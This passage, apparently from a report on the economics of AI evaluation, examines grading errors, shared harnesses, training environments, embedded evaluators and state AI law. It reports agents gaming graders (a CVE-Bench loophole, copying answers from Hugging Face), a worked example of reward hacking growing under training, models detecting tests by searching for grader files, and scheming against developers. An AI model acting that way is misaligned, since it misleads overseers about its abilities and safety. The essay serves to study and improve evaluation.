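If 20% of runs truly succeed, and the evaluation code passes 5% of failed runs but never fails a successful one, the measured success rate is 24%. A small rate of false passes has a large effect because most runs fail. At that success rate, wrongly passing 1.5% of failed runs cancels out wrongly failing 6% of successful ones.

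Whether an error is dangerous depends on what the test is for.

| Kind of test | Effect of a false fail | Effect of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Product benchmark | The product looks worse than it is | Customers buy something less capable than advertised |
| Dangerous ability | The developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs | The developer delays or restricts a model needlessly |
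| Refusal of harmful requests | A safe model looks unsafe | An unsafe model looks safe |

If missing runs lower a product benchmark score from 20% to 18.8%, the product looks worse, so the company has a commercial reason to look for them. The people who want to launch have no such reason when the test measures dangerous abilities, because a low score lets the launch go ahead. The same 6% fault could therefore last longer in the safety test, even if the same engineers maintained both.

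Evaluation code can also pass agents that should have failed, as happened in CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit real security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess is right, then times the reply to learn whether it paused. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another fault let agents reach a forbidden server without attacking the website, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

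Overstating a dangerous ability is safer than understating it, but it can still do harm. A developer may restrict a harmless model. Enough false alarms also make it rational to ignore the test, as the earlier calculation of an evaluation's value showed, and the developer may then release an unsafe model.

In tests of refusal, a model passes by declining to help. If the grader treats an empty reply as a refusal, every crash makes the model look safer. Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a WebArena grader, which accepted an empty reply to questions that had no valid answer.

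### What to do with lost runs

Leaving lost runs out of the score restores the correct 20% in the example only because the losses were random. Successful attempts at a difficult task may use more memory and time than attempts abandoned early, and so crash more often. Suppose the infrastructure loses 20% of successes and 2.5% of failures, which is still 6% of all runs. The recorded success rate is then 16%, and leaving out the lost runs raises it only to 17%.

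Most of the lost runs can also be ones that would have failed, as in Anthropic's experiment with memory limits. Excluding them would then overstate the model's ability. An evaluator who doesn't know why runs were lost can't tell whether excluding them makes the score too high or too low.

For tests of dangerous abilities, METR (2024) recommends a stricter rule for spurious failures, its term for failures that don't reflect a real limit of the model. Evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch over it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Counting lost runs first as failures and then as successes gives lower and upper limits on the real rate. The range is 18.8% to 24.8% in the original example and 16% to 22% with the uneven losses. Both ranges include the threshold, so the developer can't claim that the model is below it without rerunning the lost attempts.

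Rerunning 6% of a test takes little work, but deciding which failures are spurious can take much more, since someone has to read the logs. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this may take a lot of labour and that evaluators can err either way. They underestimate the model if they count a spurious failure as real, and overestimate it if they excuse a real failure as spurious.

The rule also doesn't help with failures that look normal. When a grader rejects a correct answer, it records an ordinary zero, without the error message that a crashed sandbox leaves. If 10.7% of recorded failures were false, as in the sample that Dong and colleagues examined, a recorded success rate of 10% would mean a real rate of nearly 20%. The share of false failures is probably lower for a task that a model can rarely do, because there would be fewer correct answers for the grader to reject. But a developer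 can't rule out an error this large without checking a sample of the failures.

### Comparisons and absolute thresholds

The stable rankings on Terminal-Bench are a fair argument against alarm. If every model loses 6% of its successes, the better model still scores higher. Someone choosing between two coding agents with clearly different scores can usually tolerate a faulty benchmark. Some safety decisions also rely on comparisons, such as whether a new model is much more capable than one the developer has already released without harm. If the developer ran the same test on both models with the same harness, some of the error cancels out.

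The effect of a grading fault on a comparison between two models cancels completely only when the fault affects both equally. The fault that Chen found raised some agents' scores by 24 percentage points and others' by 34. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first of four agents with 98.0%, but its 0.3-point lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was not statistically significant. After the correction, it ranked third with 64.4%, a statistically significant gap of almost nine points behind Qwen3.7-Plus.

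Nineteen of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench were hard ones, and after the repairs the two weakest agents scored slightly lower while most others gained. Broken hard tasks lower the scores of models that could have solved them but make little difference to models that couldn't, so they can hide part of the lead a developer is trying to measure when comparing a new model with its predecessor.

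Grading errors that leave the ranking of models unchanged can still change which models reach an absolute threshold. Suppose five models' true success rates on a dangerous task are 10%, 15%, 21%, 24% and 30%, and a faulty grader rejects a fifth of all successes. Their measured rates are 8%, 12%, 16.8%, 19.2% and 24%. The rank correlation is still 1, but only one model reaches a 20% threshold instead of three.

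## What changed where evaluation infrastructure was funded

Some organisations have paid to build better evaluation infrastructure or repair what they had. Where a small sum bought a large improvement, earlier spending was probably too low. Who paid also matters, because a developer that relies on foundations and volunteers may still be neglecting its own tests.

### Harnesses that many groups share

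The Holistic Agent Leaderboard produced the clearest gain in speed. With foundation grants and credits from OpenAI, Kapoor and colleagues cut the time needed to set up and run a benchmark from weeks to hours. Their harness accepts any agent that provides a function that takes a task and returns an answer. A single command then starts the virtual machines, records each call and its cost, grades the results and updates the leaderboard. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the team's models with the same scaffold, so the models could hardly be compared fairly on the other seven.

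Complete logs also revealed behaviour that scores don't show. The team had a language model read the logs, and it found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

A single group might still be right not to build such a harness. At $400,000 a year, an engineer's week costs about $7,700. If the harness took two engineers six months, it cost $400,000, and if it saves a week of set-up per benchmark, it would pay for itself only after about 52 benchmarks, while the leaderboard has nine. The building time is a guess, and the calculation ignores the weeks of waiting that the harness saves. But much of the benefit goes to other people, who can use the open-source code for free, which may explain why foundations helped fund it.

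Harbor, which began as the software for running Terminal-Bench, spreads the engineering work over far more tests. Each pairing of an agent with a benchmark normally needs its own code, so 22 agents and 80 benchmarks would need 1,760 connections. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead use one adapter for each benchmark and one integration for each agent, or 102 in all. They then ran eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. With three attempts at each task, this took about 318,000 runs and cost more than $300,000 in compute.

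Testing a wider range of models can change the conclusion about whether models or scaffolds affect scores more. In the controlled test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, scaffolds had a much larger effect than models, but the three models were close in ability. The eight models in the Harbor test ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the range of the models' effects on scores was 5.2 times the range of the scaffolds' effects.

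Shi and colleagues also used the results to find tasks that are hard for good reasons. They kept the 1,311 tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of attempts, and an AI auditor reduced these to 307. Human reviewers then rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. After further selection and repairs, 82 tasks remained.

One of the faults was in Harbor's own adapter for a benchmark called GAIA2. The adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out on the four tasks that reached human review. Harbor's contributors review each adapter's code and compare its scores with those from the original benchmark, but neither check had caught this. Sharing a harness saves groups a lot of duplicated work but also exposes them to the same faults.

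The UK government has also funded a shared harness. Its AI Security Institute developed Inspect, and METR moved its tests there from its own platform. METR's main business is testing models, so if it would rather use someone else's harness than maintain one, a small product team has little reason to write its own. Many groups have written their own anyway. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and names Inspect as one of three in wide use.

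### Terminal-Bench as a continuing project

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is an example of paying for maintenance. Its maintainers reset the memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that models refused to attempt and two whose solutions had become public.

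Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0 but doesn't give the size of the drop. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed a length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. Its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so generous limits can also be expensive.

The project now uses version numbers to show how much of an old result is still usable after an update. If the first number rises, as from 4.0.0 to 5.0.0, the tasks or the agent's environment have changed and evaluators need to run everything again. If only the second rises, the graders have changed, and evaluators who kept their logs can regrade the old runs without paying for new ones. If only the third rises, old scores remain valid.

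OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, whose own models compete on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench, gave grants for its leaderboard runs, as did the Laude Institute. Terminal-Bench also thanks 28 people and six companies for reporting, fixing or reviewing faulty tasks. Wei's account of popular evaluations would predict the developers' funding, because a high score is worth announcing. It applies much less to private safety tests, where a good result wins no customers and outsiders can't report faults.

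### Results that others can reuse

Organisations can also save money by not running the same test twice. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results. Ghosh, who called for a shared log format in an article on evaluation costs, oversees the project. Each record contains the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and an explanation of the scores. A tool converts output from Inspect and two other harnesses into the common format.

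According to IBM Research, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In existing records, model providers named the platform that served their model in 2% of cases and disclosed important settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time.

The project estimates that reproducing the results in its database would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 for each of roughly 230,000 results. The saving is hypothetical, since few people would want to repeat them all. The results also exclude agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost the most. Contributors can leave fields blank, which makes results easier to collect, but an evaluator who needs to know the temperature can't reuse a score that omits it.

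### The money in training environments

Developers spend heavily on sandboxes and graders when they need them for reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores guide the training. These sandboxes, which engineers call environments, contain files, tools and simulated programs. A good environment needs much the same engineering as a good agent benchmark, so this spending is the strongest counterexample to the claim that developers neglect such work in general.

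For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old supplier, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

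Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that such spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic spent $90 million and that grew fivefold, the result would be $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. Wing invests in start-ups and has no obvious reason to understate the market, but its estimate excludes environments that Anthropic builds itself. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030.

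Even the lowest of these estimates is much more than ordinary evaluations cost. Twenty million dollars would pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs 500 times. So developers must have the money and the skill to build good sandboxes and graders.

More plausibly, AI organisations fund measurement when it also improves the model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. An engineer who builds a good training grader can share the credit for the next model. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this work is highly rewarded, while someone who fixes a safety test may only have delayed a launch.

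A bad training grader also costs money immediately. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, so a faulty task that cost $200 can waste twelve times its price in compute. The cost of a faulty evaluation grader may go unnoticed until a bad model reaches users.

An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This fits the explanation, but the ratio may also reflect the fact that training uses up tasks. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, engineers may discard the task and look for a harder one, whereas evaluators want to keep the same tasks so that scores remain comparable. A better test would be whether a developer repairs the same kind of grading fault faster in training than in evaluation, but nobody seems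 to have published the dates needed to check.

### Why a training environment can be a poor test

A model's training environments may make poor tests, even though reusing them could save a developer money. The model has practised on those tasks, so a high score may only mean that it has learned to use one imitation website. The tasks may also have the wrong difficulty. Trainers told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. But a test for a new dangerous ability has to include tasks that every earlier model failed.

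Training also magnifies faults in the grader. Suppose a model's genuine attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time, but in 1% of its runs it uses a trick that always fools the grader without solving the task. The recorded pass rate is about 31%. If each round of training increases the use of an approach in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of using the trick rise by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after four rounds the model uses the trick in 55% of its runs. The recorded pass rate has risen to 69%, while the share of runs that solve the task has fallen from 30% to 13%.

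This example assumes that the model's honest attempts don't improve, though they normally would. The training grader gives the same 69% whether the model has learned to solve the task or to cheat. Only a different grader, without the same weakness, can distinguish the two cases.

Developers know about this. The people Barber and Denain consulted named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Some evidence suggests that cheating can spread beyond a single grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

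A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader wants. Measured awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. When researchers removed that awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. A safety test that looks like a familiar training environment could therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

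A developer can still use the same sandbox software and logging for training and testing. But tests need their own tasks and graders, preferably written by different people, and someone has to keep them out of the training data. That work doesn't improve a model, so the usual reason to fund training environments doesn't apply to it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators might push a developer to maintain its tests better, particularly if they can inspect the tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplies six METR employees with equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, described in *Our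 first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is no longer enough. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught the incident. Apollo Research also argues that detecting "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, isn't central to building a product, so outside specialists can pool the expertise and spread the cost over several companies. This would remedy the externality described earlier, provided that most companies take part.

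The table shows what the evaluators examine.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | First report: how much AI speeds up the company's research |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitoring systems |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
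| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations |

Transluce's assignment bears most directly on evaluation infrastructure. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and cheating on graders. They can read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and try some of their own tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body at the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full report.

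This could be valuable because almost nobody outside the large developers has examined their private tests. In six weeks, Transluce may find a broken grader, but it can't observe whether OpenAI keeps its graders working over the following year. The two organisations plan to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would be much better suited to catching gradual decay.

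Other restrictions may limit what evaluators learn. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An engineer who knows that task 31 is broken might mention it only there. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

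Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

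AI developers don't pay for most of the evaluators. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. METR instead raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This is a large sum for a non-profit, but Anthropic spends about as much on compute in 16 hours.

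Taking no money from developers helps METR and Transluce stay independent, but it also lets total evaluation grow while developers' own budgets for it stay the same. An embedded evaluator that reads internal test results still depends on those budgets, because a misleading score is still misleading when an outsider reads it. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

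### What the law requires

The companies agreed to these programmes voluntarily, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling its own commitments under the accord. The pledge covers admitting evaluators but not maintaining an evaluation harness, which is much harder to verify.

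*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers of frontier models design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, so that government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

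These rules could improve evaluation indirectly. A developer that publishes a list of dangerous abilities and promises to test for them needs at least some working tests, and outsiders can ask for the results. But a duty to publish a framework doesn't set a minimum number of runs, engineers or repairs, so a company can write a modest framework and comply with it using a poor harness. It could even have a reason to promise less, if detailed promises are easier to break.

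Fines are also small. New York's reach $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic spends on compute in less than 14 minutes. In the earlier example, an evaluation was worth −$0.07 million to a developer that bore $40 million of the damage from a faulty release. A $1 million fine for every faulty release would raise that only to −$0.06 million. The fine would have to be nearly $6 million for the evaluation to break even. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could easily cost more than the fine.

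Illinois comes closest to requiring maintenance. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The effect will depend on what auditors check. An auditor who only confirms that a developer ran the tests it promised would approve a harness with a broken grader, but one who also ran checks like Chen's, such as submitting an agent that does nothing, could find many such faults with little effort. The developer would then need someone to repair them, and would have to expect the same checks a year later.
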